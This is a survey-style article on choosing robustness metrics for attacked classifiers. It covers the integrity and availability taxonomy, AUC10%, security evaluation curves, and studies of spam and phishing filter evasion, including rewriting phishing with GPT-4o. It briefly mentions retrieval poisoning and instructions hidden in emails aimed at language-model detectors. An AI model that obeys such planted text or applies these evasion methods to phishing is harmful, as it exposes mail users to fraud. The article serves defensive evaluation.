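# Choosing Robustness Metrics by Attack Type and Security Goal

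## Security goals, attack routes and the error rates that measure them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Much of the early work concerned detectors such as spam filters, network intrusion detectors and biometric access systems, which classify incoming items as legitimate or malicious. A spammer wants an advertisement to reach the inbox, while a dishonest merchant may want a detector to block a competitor's customers. A robustness metric measures how well a system performs under such attacks. Researchers use many of these metrics, and the same attack can improve one while worsening another. If an attacker gets a spam filter to accept everything, for instance, it makes no errors on legitimate mail but misses all spam. The right metric depends on what the attacker wants and which part of the system the attacker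 can reach.

### Errors, thresholds and the ROC curve

A detector that sorts inputs into two classes can produce four outcomes. In security work "positive" means "flagged as malicious".

| | Detector flags the input | Detector accepts the input |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious input | True positive | False negative |
| Legitimate input | False positive | True negative |

The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of malicious inputs. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of legitimate inputs. The true positive rate, also called the detection rate, is one minus the false negative rate. A spammer who rewrites spam without changing the filter can raise the false negative rate but not the false positive rate, because the false positive rate is calculated only from legitimate inputs. Accuracy is the share of all inputs that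 the detector classifies correctly, so it depends on both error rates and on the share of inputs that are malicious.

Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious inputs but also flags more legitimate ones. The operating point is the threshold in use and the two error rates that result from it. To compare detectors without committing to one threshold, evaluators draw the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

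Large parts of the curve have no practical use. Nobody would run a spam filter that blocks 40% of legitimate mail, however much spam it caught. For this reason Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, measured spam filters and intrusion detectors by the part of the area that lies at low false positive rates:

AUC10% = ∫ TPR d(FPR), from FPR = 0 to FPR = 0.1

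Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. A detector that catches every malicious input at every threshold in this range scores the maximum, 0.1. A random guesser flags malicious and legitimate inputs equally often, so TPR equals FPR and the integral is 0.1² / 2 = 0.005. Dividing a score by 0.1 gives the average detection rate over the range, so an AUC10% of 0.08 corresponds to 80%.

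AUC and AUC10% both measure ranking, but a deployed detector classifies each email by comparing its score with a threshold. Suppose that legitimate emails score between 0.1 and 0.3, spam scores between 0.7 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. An attack then lowers all the spam scores to between 0.35 and 0.45. Every spam message still scores above every legitimate one, so AUC stays at 1 and AUC10% at 0.1, yet all the spam passes the filter. This is a failure of calibration, because an operator who noticed it could fix it by lowering the threshold to 0.33. An attack that mixed the spam scores in among the legitimate ones would be worse, since no threshold could then separate them. Distinguishing these situations requires both an area and the error rates at the deployed threshold.

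Published evaluations often omit one or both. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reviewed defences against poisoned documents that attackers plant in the collections language models search before answering. Twelve of the works it reviewed gave no false positive rate at the deployed operating point, and only one gave a ranking metric. Without a false positive rate, a filter that discards every document looks like a perfect defence.

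### Three axes of attack

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) proposed classifying attacks along three axes: influence, security violation and specificity. Most later work builds on this classification.

Influence describes what the attacker can affect. In a "causative" attack, the attacker controls some of the training data; most researchers now call this poisoning. In an "exploratory" attack, the attacker targets the trained model without affecting its training, usually by changing the inputs. Changing inputs this way is commonly called evasion, but exploratory attacks also include probing a model for information.

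The second axis follows from a defender's two goals. The integrity goal is to keep attackers away from whatever the detector protects. False negatives violate it because they let through malicious inputs, which can then do harm. The availability goal is to keep attackers from disrupting normal operation. False positives tend to violate it because the detector itself then turns legitimate users away. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy as a third type of violation, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the model.

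Barreno and colleagues illustrated the first two axes with a spam filter that judges messages by their words:

| | Integrity violation | Availability violation |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The attacker sends harmless mail containing the words of a planned spam, and the retrained filter lets the spam through | The attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, and the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |
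| Evasion | The attacker disguises or replaces the words that give the spam away | The attacker forges the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, and the replies flood the victim's inbox |

The attack in the top left cell may require little of the attacker. A filter that checks only which words are present cannot distinguish the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" from the innocent "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If the filter learns from enough messages like the second, the first may pass. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the spam campaign starts, and it is less effective when the spam contains words that strongly indicate spam.

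Specificity runs from targeted attacks, which aim at one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate ones, which aim at any member of a broad class. A spammer with one particular message to deliver is at the targeted end, and one who will accept any of a thousand variants is at the other. In studies of image classifiers, however, a "targeted" attack often means one that forces a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, separates these two meanings. Attack specificity describes which inputs the attacker wants misclassified, and error specificity describes whether the attacker needs one particular wrong answer or will accept any. Error specificity affects the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. For the same set of attempts, the rate cannot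 be higher when only one wrong label counts as success than when any wrong label does.

### From the attacker's goal to a cost function

Barreno and colleagues' main contribution to measurement is expressing these categories as costs. They write C(x, f(x), y) for the defender's cost when the classifier f gives the label f(x) to an input x whose true label is y. If 1 means malicious and 0 means legitimate, the cost is high for an integrity attack when y = 1 and f(x) = 0, and for an availability attack when y = 0 and f(x) = 1. A targeted attack has a high cost for a handful of inputs and a negligible cost for the rest, while an indiscriminate attack spreads the cost over a whole class. The defender's loss is the sum of C over all inputs in the evaluation.

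The familiar error rates fall out of this sum as special cases. Let each false negative cost a, each false positive cost b and each correct answer nothing, and let π be the share of inputs that are malicious. Then

average cost = a × π × FNR + b × (1 − π) × FPR

where FNR is the false negative rate. If the attack concerns integrity, a dominates and the false negative rate is the quantity to watch. If it concerns availability in Barreno's sense, b dominates and the false positive rate takes that place. Setting a = b = 1 gives the overall error rate, which is one minus accuracy. Anyone who evaluates a detector by accuracy alone has therefore assumed that a missed intrusion and a blocked customer do equal harm.

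A report on an integrity attack should also include the false positive rate. A defender can always bring the false negative rate to zero by flagging everything, so a low false negative rate is meaningful only alongside the false positive rate at the same threshold.

The formula does not suit targeted attacks because it gives all false negatives the same weight and all false positives the same weight. When an attacker cares about only one message, a successful attack barely changes an error rate averaged over ten thousand messages, so the evaluator has to check the outcome for that message. A single outcome shows only whether one attack succeeded. In a sound experiment, the evaluator therefore mounts a separate attack for each of many targets and reports the attack success rate.

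Barreno and colleagues assume for simplicity that whatever harms the defender benefits the attacker equally, and they note that their argument does not depend on this assumption. In practice, the attacker's gain can differ from the defender's loss. For example, a spammer may disguise a message so heavily that it passes the filter but no reader can understand it. That message still counts as a success for the attacker in the false negative rate, even though it sells nothing.

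### The order of moves

The remaining axis, influence, determines which data an evaluator has to alter. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack as a game between defender and attacker. The defender moves first by choosing a learning procedure H, such as a type of classifier and its settings. In the evasion game, the attacker then chooses a procedure A_E for producing the inputs the classifier will receive. Neither player makes any further choices. A training set X comes from a source the attacker has not altered, H turns X into a classifier f, and A_E produces the evaluation data, possibly with full knowledge of X and f. The players then add up the costs.

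In the poisoning game, the attacker chooses a second procedure, A_T, which shapes the training data before H learns from them. The rest of the game is unchanged. The attacker now influences the classifier as well as the inputs, and can do all the damage at the training stage.

The experimental design follows from these sequences. To simulate evasion, the evaluator trains the detector once on clean data and alters the malicious items in the test set. To simulate poisoning, the evaluator alters the training set, retrains the detector for each version of the attack, and usually tests it on clean data to measure how the corrupted model handles ordinary inputs. Simulating a backdoor, which responds to a planted trigger, requires changes to both sets.

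In the evasion game, A_E may depend on f, so the attacker responds to the particular classifier in place. Samples built to attack one model can be harmless to a second, even if samples built for the second would easily defeat it. A fair comparison therefore needs a new attack for each model, a requirement evaluators have often neglected. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), describes how researchers repeatedly tested defences against weak attackers and published them, and stronger attacks then broke them. It cites an exercise in which Tramèr and colleagues tailored attacks to individual defences and got past 13 of them.

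### Why cross-validation fails, and what replaces it

The standard way to estimate how a classifier will perform is cross-validation. The designer divides the collected data into, for example, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, repeats this until each part has served as the test set, and averages the results. Bootstrapping is similar but draws random samples with replacement. Both methods assume stationarity, meaning that the data the classifier receives in operation follow the same distribution as the collected data.

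Attackers violate that assumption. The collected data show how spammers wrote before the filter went into service, and spammers will change their writing because of it. More data or more cross-validation folds will not help, because they only give a more precise estimate of how the filter would perform if spammers did not react. Biggio, Fumera and Roli also distinguish the problem from ordinary drift, such as a gradual change in the topics of legitimate mail. With drift, the usual question is how fast a classifier recovers, whereas a security evaluation has to find the serious threats before deployment by simulating attacks that may not have happened yet.

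Their procedure has four steps.

1. **Attack scenario.** The evaluator states the attacker's goal in terms of violation and specificity, then what the attacker knows: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the model's parameters, any feedback from the system. Next comes what the attacker can change, including how many items and which features, within the limits of the application. A malicious program still has to run after the attacker has modified it. From all this the evaluator derives the attack that best serves the goal.
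2. **Data model.** The evaluator translates the scenario into probabilities, separately for training and test data. The model is p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A | Y) p(X | Y, A), where Y is the class, X the features, and A records whether the attacker has manipulated the item. The three factors give the mix of classes, the share of each class that the attacker manipulates, and what manipulated and untouched items look like. Whatever the attack does not affect keeps the distribution of the original data.
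3. **Construction of training and test sets.** Starting from ordinary cross-validation or bootstrap splits, the evaluator builds new sets by drawing a class for each item, then whether the attacker has manipulated it, then its features. If no formula describes the manipulated items, the evaluator draws them from a pool of simulated attacks. A set that the attack does not touch stays as it was.
4. **Measurement.** The evaluator trains and tests on the new sets and computes the chosen metric in the usual way.

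If every spammer disguises every message, the probability of manipulation in the test data is 1 for malicious items and 0 for legitimate ones. In the training data it is 0 for both. When an attacker instead poisons the training data by injecting malicious samples, the manipulated items appear there and raise the proportion of malicious items, while the test data are not manipulated.

The third step still uses resampling, so the procedure keeps the classical methods but corrects the distribution to which they apply. The result still depends on the data set and on the attack the evaluator thought of. Biggio, Fumera and Roli acknowledge both limits, noting that the method is empirical and that its guidance on simulating attacks is general. A good score shows resistance to the simulated attack, but not necessarily to a better one.

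### The security evaluation curve

One run of the procedure measures performance at only one level of attack, so Biggio, Corona and colleagues advise repeating it for different levels of the attacker's knowledge and capability in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). The security evaluation curve plots performance against attack strength, which is how much the attacker can change or control, such as the number of words changed in an email or the share of the training data under the attacker's control. At zero strength the curve shows clean performance, which is all that cross-validation estimates. The slope shows how quickly performance falls as the attack gets stronger.

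For an integrity attack, the vertical axis should show the detection rate at a fixed threshold, or AUC10% if the evaluator wants to compare rankings. Overall accuracy would understate the attack's effect because it also counts legitimate inputs, which an evading attacker does not alter.

A made-up example shows why one point on the curve is not enough.

| Features changed by the attacker | Detector A catches | Detector B catches |
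|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% |
| 10 | 20% | 60% |

Detector A wins when there is no attack or a weak one, but loses badly against a strong one. Rankings of real models also change with attack strength. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers under evasion, where attack strength is the maximum size of the change allowed to the image. RobustBench, the main public ranking of such models, compares them at a single size. When Scionis and colleagues varied the size, nearly every defence changed rank. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, 17 defences moved at least five places under one common measure of size.

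Their formal definition also shows that measured curves can overstate robustness. For each input there is a smallest change that makes the model err, and the height of the true curve at strength ε is the share of inputs for which that change is larger than ε. Evaluators usually cannot compute the smallest change, so they run an attack that searches for a small one. The attack may find a larger change than necessary or none at all, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. A high curve can therefore result from a weak attack as well as from a strong defence. Scionis and colleagues reduce this bias by running many attacks and keeping the smallest successful change for each input, but this method cannot prove that the measured curve matches the true one.

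Evaluators who want a single number can average the curve. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which tests cybersecurity classifiers, uses a Robustness Index equal to the mean accuracy over all attack strengths from zero to a chosen maximum. The choice of maximum can change which detector scores higher. Averaging the detection rates in the table the same way, with straight lines between the points, puts detector A ahead by 92.5% to 85% when the maximum is 5 changes, but detector B ahead by 77.5% to 73.75% when it is 10. An average is close to meaningless without its range, and even with the range it doesn't show where the curves cross.

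Robustness can also be summarized by how much work evasion takes. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, use the "hardness of evasion", the average minimum number of features that an attacker must change for a malicious item to pass. This average equals the area under the whole security evaluation curve if the curve shows the detection rate under the best possible attack at each strength. A few items that are very hard to disguise can raise the average even when most pass after one or two changes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that studies of attacks also mix success rates at a fixed budget with median sizes of change, which makes the studies harder to compare. Publishing the curve avoids this problem because readers can calculate each of these numbers from it.

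The evaluator has to decide how far the horizontal axis should extend by judging what the attacker could do. For poisoning, Barreno and colleagues cite a result by Kearns and Li that gives some guidance. It concerns an attacker who has arbitrary control over a share β of the training examples. If the learner aims for an error rate of at most ε, the attacker can in general prevent success once β reaches ε / (1 + ε), which is about 9% of the data for a target error of 10%. This result describes the worst case in one formal model of learning, so a practical attack may need a larger share. It still suggests that a poisoning curve that stops at 1% omits relevant attacks, unless the evaluator can argue that nobody could inject more.

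### Integrity and availability in the literature

Once the security violation is clear, an evaluator can use the cost function to decide what to measure. However, the literature does not name violations consistently, and it uses "availability" in at least three ways.

Barreno and colleagues tie availability attacks mainly to false positives, where the detector blocks legitimate input. A year later Huang and colleagues, a group that includes three of the same researchers, defined an availability attack as one that causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable. A few lines later, though, their explanation returns to legitimate inputs that the filter wrongly blocks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues also refer to a high number of both kinds of error, and Zhang and colleagues refer to a fall in the system's overall accuracy. This broader definition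 became the usual one in poisoning research, and the matching metric is accuracy or error on clean test data.

The third use comes from general computer security. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines an availability breakdown as a disruption of other users' timely and reliable access to a system's outputs or functions. Response time, the share of requests served and the cost of each request would measure that disruption. The taxonomy accordingly includes energy-latency attacks, which make a model slow and expensive to run, though its answers may remain correct. But the document's chapter on poisoning returns to the second use, describing availability poisoning as indiscriminate degradation of the model on all samples.

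The definition of integrity has also widened. Barreno and colleagues define an integrity violation as a malicious input that gets through, while Vassilev and colleagues define it as any interference that makes the system perform against its purpose and give the predictions the attacker wants. The wider definition suits models with more than two possible answers, where "getting through" has no clear meaning. It also covers some errors that the older definition would have counted as availability violations.

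Poisoned training data can make a spam filter block one important email, such as a job offer. Suppose the filter handles 10,000 legitimate messages and 10,000 spam messages. Before the attack, it wrongly blocked 10 legitimate messages and missed 200 spam messages. Blocking the job offer raises the number of wrongly blocked messages to 11.

| Meaning of "availability" | Matching metric | Effect of the attack on it |
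|---|---|---|
| The detector blocks legitimate input | False positive rate | Rises from 0.10% to 0.11% |
| The model loses accuracy in general | Accuracy | Falls from 98.950% to 98.945% |
| Users lose timely access to the system | Response time, share of requests served | None |

Under the first meaning, this is a targeted availability violation, and the false positive rate rises, but too little for an operator to notice. Under the second, it hardly counts as a violation. Under the third, the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The filter responded promptly, so it remained available, but the recipient lost access to a message in the mail service that the filter is part of. The NIST scheme puts targeted poisoning under integrity, because the attacker obtained a chosen wrong prediction. Two standard references thus give the same attack opposite labels, although the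 loss is the same in both. That loss can be measured by whether the filter blocks the targeted email, or by the attack's success rate over many such targets.

It is safer to start with what people lose. An attack threatens integrity when the model accepts harmful input or gives a wrong output that the attacker chose. It threatens availability when legitimate users lose the service because of blocked input, general inaccuracy, delay or cost. When both descriptions fit, as with the job offer, availability is the more informative label because the recipient loses a legitimate message, and the word "targeted" is a warning against relying on averages.

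General inaccuracy is the easiest of these losses to detect. Vassilev and colleagues observe that indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found this for label flipping, in which the attacker mislabels training examples. However, backdoors in the same experiments often left performance on clean data largely intact.

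Attacks that cause delay may not change the error rates. Barreno and colleagues describe an inbox flooded with bounce messages and angry replies. These messages are not spam, so a filter that delivers them makes no mistake. Its false positive rate, false negative rate and accuracy can all stay the same even though the owner can no longer find important mail. Barreno and colleagues also described an attacker who delays everyone's mail by sending many emails with image attachments to a filter that is slow to analyse pictures. They considered such attacks on the learning component uncommon in 2010, and Biggio, Corona and colleagues still wrote in 2014 that evasion attacks on availability were not of current interest. An evaluator who wants to measure these attacks needs to time the delays and count undelivered messages.

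## Spam rewritten to pass a filter

A spammer who cannot influence a filter's training can still reword a message until the filter accepts it. This is an evasion attack on integrity, and it usually takes one of two forms. In good-word insertion, the spammer adds words that are common in legitimate mail but rare in spam, such as "meeting". In bad-word obfuscation, the spammer disguises words typical of spam, such as by writing "cheap" as "che4p", which people can still read but the filter no longer recognises. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2018) date the start of adversarial machine learning to research on spam filters in 2004. Those studies dealt with linear filters, for which the best attack is easy to work out.

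### The best attack on a linear filter

A linear filter gives every word in its vocabulary a weight, which is positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it suggests legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words an email contains, plus a constant called the bias:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x_i is 1 if word i appears in the email and 0 if it does not, w_i is the word's weight and b is the bias. The filter flags the email if g(x) is zero or more. Take a filter with a bias of −0.5 and five words:

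| Word | viagra | cheap | offer | meeting | thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +2.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

A spam message containing the first three words scores 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 4.0, so the filter flags it. The spammer can disguise a word with a positive weight or insert one with a negative weight. Either change lowers the score by the absolute value of that word's weight, regardless of any other changes. If the spammer can change at most n_max words, the best attack is therefore to go through the vocabulary in descending order of absolute weight and make every change that lowers the score until reaching that limit.

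| Change | Score afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | Flagged |
| Disguise "viagra" | 2.0 | Flagged |
| Disguise "cheap" | 0.5 | Flagged |
| Insert "meeting" | −0.7 | Accepted |

A spammer who only inserted good words could get no lower than 2.0 against this filter.

An evaluator can fix the budget and record the detection rate, or record the smallest budget that lets each message evade the filter. For the message above, that budget is three words. A second spam message that contains only "cheap" and "offer" needs two changes, and a third that contains only "offer" needs one. The filter catches all three messages at a budget of zero words, two messages at a budget of one word, one message at two words and none at three. The average smallest budget is two words.

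Zhang and colleagues use that average as their measure of hardness of evasion. It can distinguish between filters that have the same detection rate at a fixed budget. Suppose every spam passes a second filter after a single word change. With a budget of three words, both filters have a detection rate of zero, although the second takes half as many changes on average to evade.

The two metrics also imply different attackers. A spammer who makes the fewest possible changes stops as soon as the score drops below the threshold, and so must know exactly where the threshold is. A spammer who can make a fixed number of changes uses all of them to push the score as low as possible. Zhang and colleagues prefer the second model when the attacker has only an approximate copy of the filter, because the original may still catch a message that barely passes the copy.

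The choice also affects AUC10%, which measures only ranking. Spam that scores just below the threshold may still rank above nearly all legitimate mail, so AUC10% better suits the fixed-budget attack, which minimises the score regardless of any threshold.

### The TREC 2007 experiment

Biggio and colleagues used the fixed-budget attack to choose between eight spam filters. Their data came from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate emails and 50,199 spam messages. They took the first 20,000 emails in order of arrival, trained the filters on the first 10,000 and tested them on the other 10,000, so that the filters learned only from mail that arrived before the test messages.

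Four of the filters were linear support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the widest gap between the two classes. The other four used logistic regression, which fits the probability that an email is spam. The four filters for each method used vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words, chosen by how much each word's presence reveals about the class. For each value of n_max, Biggio and colleagues modified every spam email in the test set and left the legitimate mail unchanged.

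Without an attack, the eight filters had almost the same AUC10%, so a designer relying on the ordinary test could have picked any of them. As n_max grew, their scores fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the most robust at every attack strength, but even its AUC10% fell to zero, as did that of every other filter, between 30 and 50 changed words. An AUC10% of zero means that a filter catches no spam at any threshold that blocks up to 10% of legitimate mail.

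Biggio and colleagues chose AUC10% because blocking a legitimate email does much more harm than letting a spam through. The metric suits a designer comparing filters before a threshold has been set. But it weights every false positive rate from 0 to 10% equally, and a mail provider may tolerate only the bottom of that range. A filter that caught nothing below a false positive rate of 1% and everything above it would score 0.09 out of 0.1, yet be useless to a provider with a 1% limit. Once the threshold is known, the detection rate at that threshold is more informative. Zhang and colleagues reported detection at a false positive rate of 1%. Fixing the rate also makes comparisons between filters fairer because, as they note, filters with higher false positive rates may be easier to evade.

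In their own experiment, also on TREC 2007, Zhang and colleagues tested a way to choose a filter's vocabulary. Designers often drop words to save computation, but a smaller vocabulary can let a spammer evade the filter with fewer changes, even when accuracy is unaffected. They selected words by a weighted sum of accuracy and how hard the filter was to evade. From a pool of 500 words, they built SVM filters that used 100 to 400. Without an attack, these filters did not differ significantly from ones built for accuracy alone, but under attack they always caught significantly more spam.

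Computing hardness of evasion requires a simulated attack on every candidate filter, so a measure based on the weights alone would be convenient. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, investigated whether combining several classifiers could improve robustness by making the weights more even. The intuition is that a spammer has to change more words if no single word matters much. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between the evenness of their weights and their hardness of evasion. They suggest that evenness fails as a measure because it ignores which words occur in spam and how far above the threshold the spam scores.

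### What the spammer has to find out

In the TREC experiment, the simulated spammer knows every weight in the filter. Biggio and Roli describe perfect knowledge as a worst case that gives an upper bound on the damage. This bound is useful for judging one filter, but it can mislead someone choosing between two filters if real attackers know less.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, measured what it takes to acquire the knowledge. Their spammer can send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones it blocks. Each test is a query. The spammer also has an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and pays a cost for departing from it:

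a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

xᵃ is the ideal message and aᵢ is the cost of changing word i. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter accepts. If changing any word has a cost of 1, the minimal adversarial cost equals the smallest successful budget. Lowd and Meek asked how many queries the spammer needs to find a message whose cost is close to that minimum.

Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts from a legitimate email that passes the filter and treats every difference from the ideal spam as a change. It undoes changes one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still passes. It also tries to replace two changes with a single different one, and it stops when neither step helps. For linear filters whose features record whether each word is present, Lowd and Meek proved that the result has at most twice the minimum number of changes, if all changes count equally.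 The number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the vocabulary. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the approach to a broader family that includes some non-linear classifiers.

They tested the algorithm on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One was naive Bayes, which weighs each word separately by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The other was maximum entropy, also called logistic regression. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack on naive Bayes changed 23 words and used 261,000 queries, while the median attack on maximum entropy changed 10 words and used 119,000 queries. With only 1,000 common words, the attacks used fewer queries (25,000 for naive Bayes and 10,000 for maximum entropy) but changed more words (34 and 12).

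These medians leave out the runs that failed at the start because the algorithm never found a word that changed the filter's decision. That happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expected a spammer to overcome most such failures by starting from different emails. Even so, a median should be reported with the share of attempts it covers, because it doesn't reflect the attacks that a filter stops completely.

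In a companion study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked at insertion alone. They counted the words needed to get half of the currently blocked spam past each filter, with the average number of queries in brackets:

| How the spammer finds good words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public text, without queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
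| Takes the first good words that queries reveal | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searches for the best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The guessed words were common in sources such as news articles and rare in spam. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them.

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate. It was also harder to evade by guessing. But it gave some words very large negative weights, and spammers who could find those words by sending queries evaded it more easily than naive Bayes. Which filter is more robust therefore depends on whether spammers can send queries. Lowd and Meek point out that 100,000 queries are reasonable for a spammer with 10 million emails to deliver, whereas even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

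Spammers with suitable data can also attack a filter without querying it. Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker who trains a substitute filter on 500 emails and attacks that instead. When the attacker knew which words the real filter used and changed up to 20 words, the spam passed that filter almost every time. Assuming that an attacker knows the filter's weights perfectly is therefore less extreme than it seems, at least for small vocabularies.

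Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Their query-based attacks reduced the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and more than 99%. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. But the test used the same lists of good words as the retraining messages, so it doesn't show how the filters would perform against a spammer with a new list. Retraining also gives attackers a way to influence what the filter learns.

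### Text rewritten by language models

Inserted words and odd spellings can make a message look strange, but a language model can reword the whole text and keep its request. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this "stealth rewriting" in *SoK*, a review of 56 studies of phishing written by language models. Phishing emails try to trick people into revealing information or taking a harmful action, so they have to deceive the reader as well as the filter.

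Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails from two public collections. They told it to keep the sender and the request, greet the recipient properly, and remove urgency, deadlines and sums of money. They sent the rewritten emails to Gmail accounts and counted an email as detected if it went to the spam folder, or, for the commercial filter Proofpoint, if it was quarantined. Accuracy fell for every detector they tested. Where an email lands is close to what a phisher cares about, and it may be all an evaluator can see of a commercial filter's output. But without the filter's scores, an evaluator cannot calculate AUC10% or tell whether a different threshold would have caught the rewritten emails.

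Some metrics do not measure whether a filter catches an email. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that phishing emails written by language models were more similar in text to legitimate emails than older phishing emails were. This suggests that they are harder to detect, but two emails can be similar in most respects and still differ in the one feature a filter relies on.

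Other evaluations report a fall in accuracy, which can confuse missed phishing with blocked legitimate mail. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, trained two detectors on collections totalling 82,255 emails. One was logistic regression on word frequencies, and the other was DistilBERT, a small language model that takes the context of each word into account. They tested both on ordinary emails, on 5,000 computer-generated phishing emails, and on 275 emails that automated tools had altered by changing words or characters. Accuracy on the altered emails fell from about 99% to 64% for both detectors. The error rates tell a different story:

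| Test emails | Phishing missed: logistic regression | Phishing missed: DistilBERT | Legitimate mail flagged: logistic regression | Legitimate mail flagged: DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Computer-generated phishing | 15.0% | 11.0% | – | – |
| Altered | 12.9% | 9.2% | 69.6% | 75.9% |

Most of the lost accuracy came from legitimate emails that the detectors flagged. A phisher gains nothing from altering legitimate mail, so these errors provide little evidence about evasion. The altered emails also came from a different collection than the training data, which may account for some of the errors. For an integrity attack, the relevant change is the rise in missed phishing. Both detectors missed a larger share of the computer-generated emails than of the deliberately altered ones. The gap between the two detectors is six of the 163 phishing emails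 in the altered set.

Language models used as detectors showed a similar pattern. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, and found attack success rates of 10–40% for methods that included rewording, translation and instructions hidden in the email. When the test emails were in Bangla instead of English, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped from 97.2% to 70.9%. This drop came from legitimate emails being flagged, not from phishing emails evading detection, because the false positive rate rose from 2.4% to 30.6% and the detection rate rose from 88.9% to 100%. The published percentages are consistent with a test of nine phishing emails and about 170 legitimate ones, in which case a single phishing email would change the detection rate by 11 percentage points.

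The attack success rate avoids this mixing of errors if it covers only malicious emails, but it can hide a classifier's poor accuracy before the attack. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) tested five classifiers against DeepWordBug, a tool that alters characters within words. The tool succeeded in 97.3% of attempts against logistic regression, changing 22% of the words and using 78 queries per email on average. It succeeded in only 37.7% against a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an email by the most similar training examples. These rates leave out emails that the classifier already got wrong, and the nearest-neighbour classifier got more than half of them wrong before any attack, so its low attack success rate would be a poor reason to deploy it.

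When the same study cleaned up the altered text before classifying it again, logistic regression correctly labelled 406 of the 431 successful attack emails. But DeepWordBug had produced those emails to fool the classifier without the cleaning step, and a phisher who knew about that step would test emails against it.

Comparisons between detectors can also be uneven when an attack suits one detector better than the others. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), an LSTM, a neural network that reads text in sequence, lost the most accuracy under an attack that suited it better because the attack chose words using scores calculated with an LSTM.

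### Whether the message still works

Lowd and Meek's cost function could capture the loss of persuasiveness, which the false negative rate does not measure, since removing a product's name should have a higher cost than removing most other words. But in their experiments, they gave every word the same cost. Biggio and colleagues made a similar simplification in the TREC experiment by changing the lists of features rather than the emails themselves, so nobody had to write a readable advertisement with 40 changed words.

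Biggio and Roli note that the early attacks could fool linear filters without significantly affecting readability. In 2005, spammers also began putting their text into images, which hid the words from text filters but left the sales pitch intact. A disguise can also make an email look more suspicious to a filter. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) examined 386 phishing emails with SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. Encoding the text or placing it in images tended to go with lower spam scores, but malformed page code went with higher ones.

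A more complete metric would be responses per message sent, which is the share of messages that pass the filter multiplied by the share of recipients who then respond. If rewriting raises the first share from 10% to 40% but lowers the second from 4% to 1%, the attacker gains nothing, because both versions bring four responses per 1,000 messages. A detection rate would show only the fourfold increase in delivered mail.

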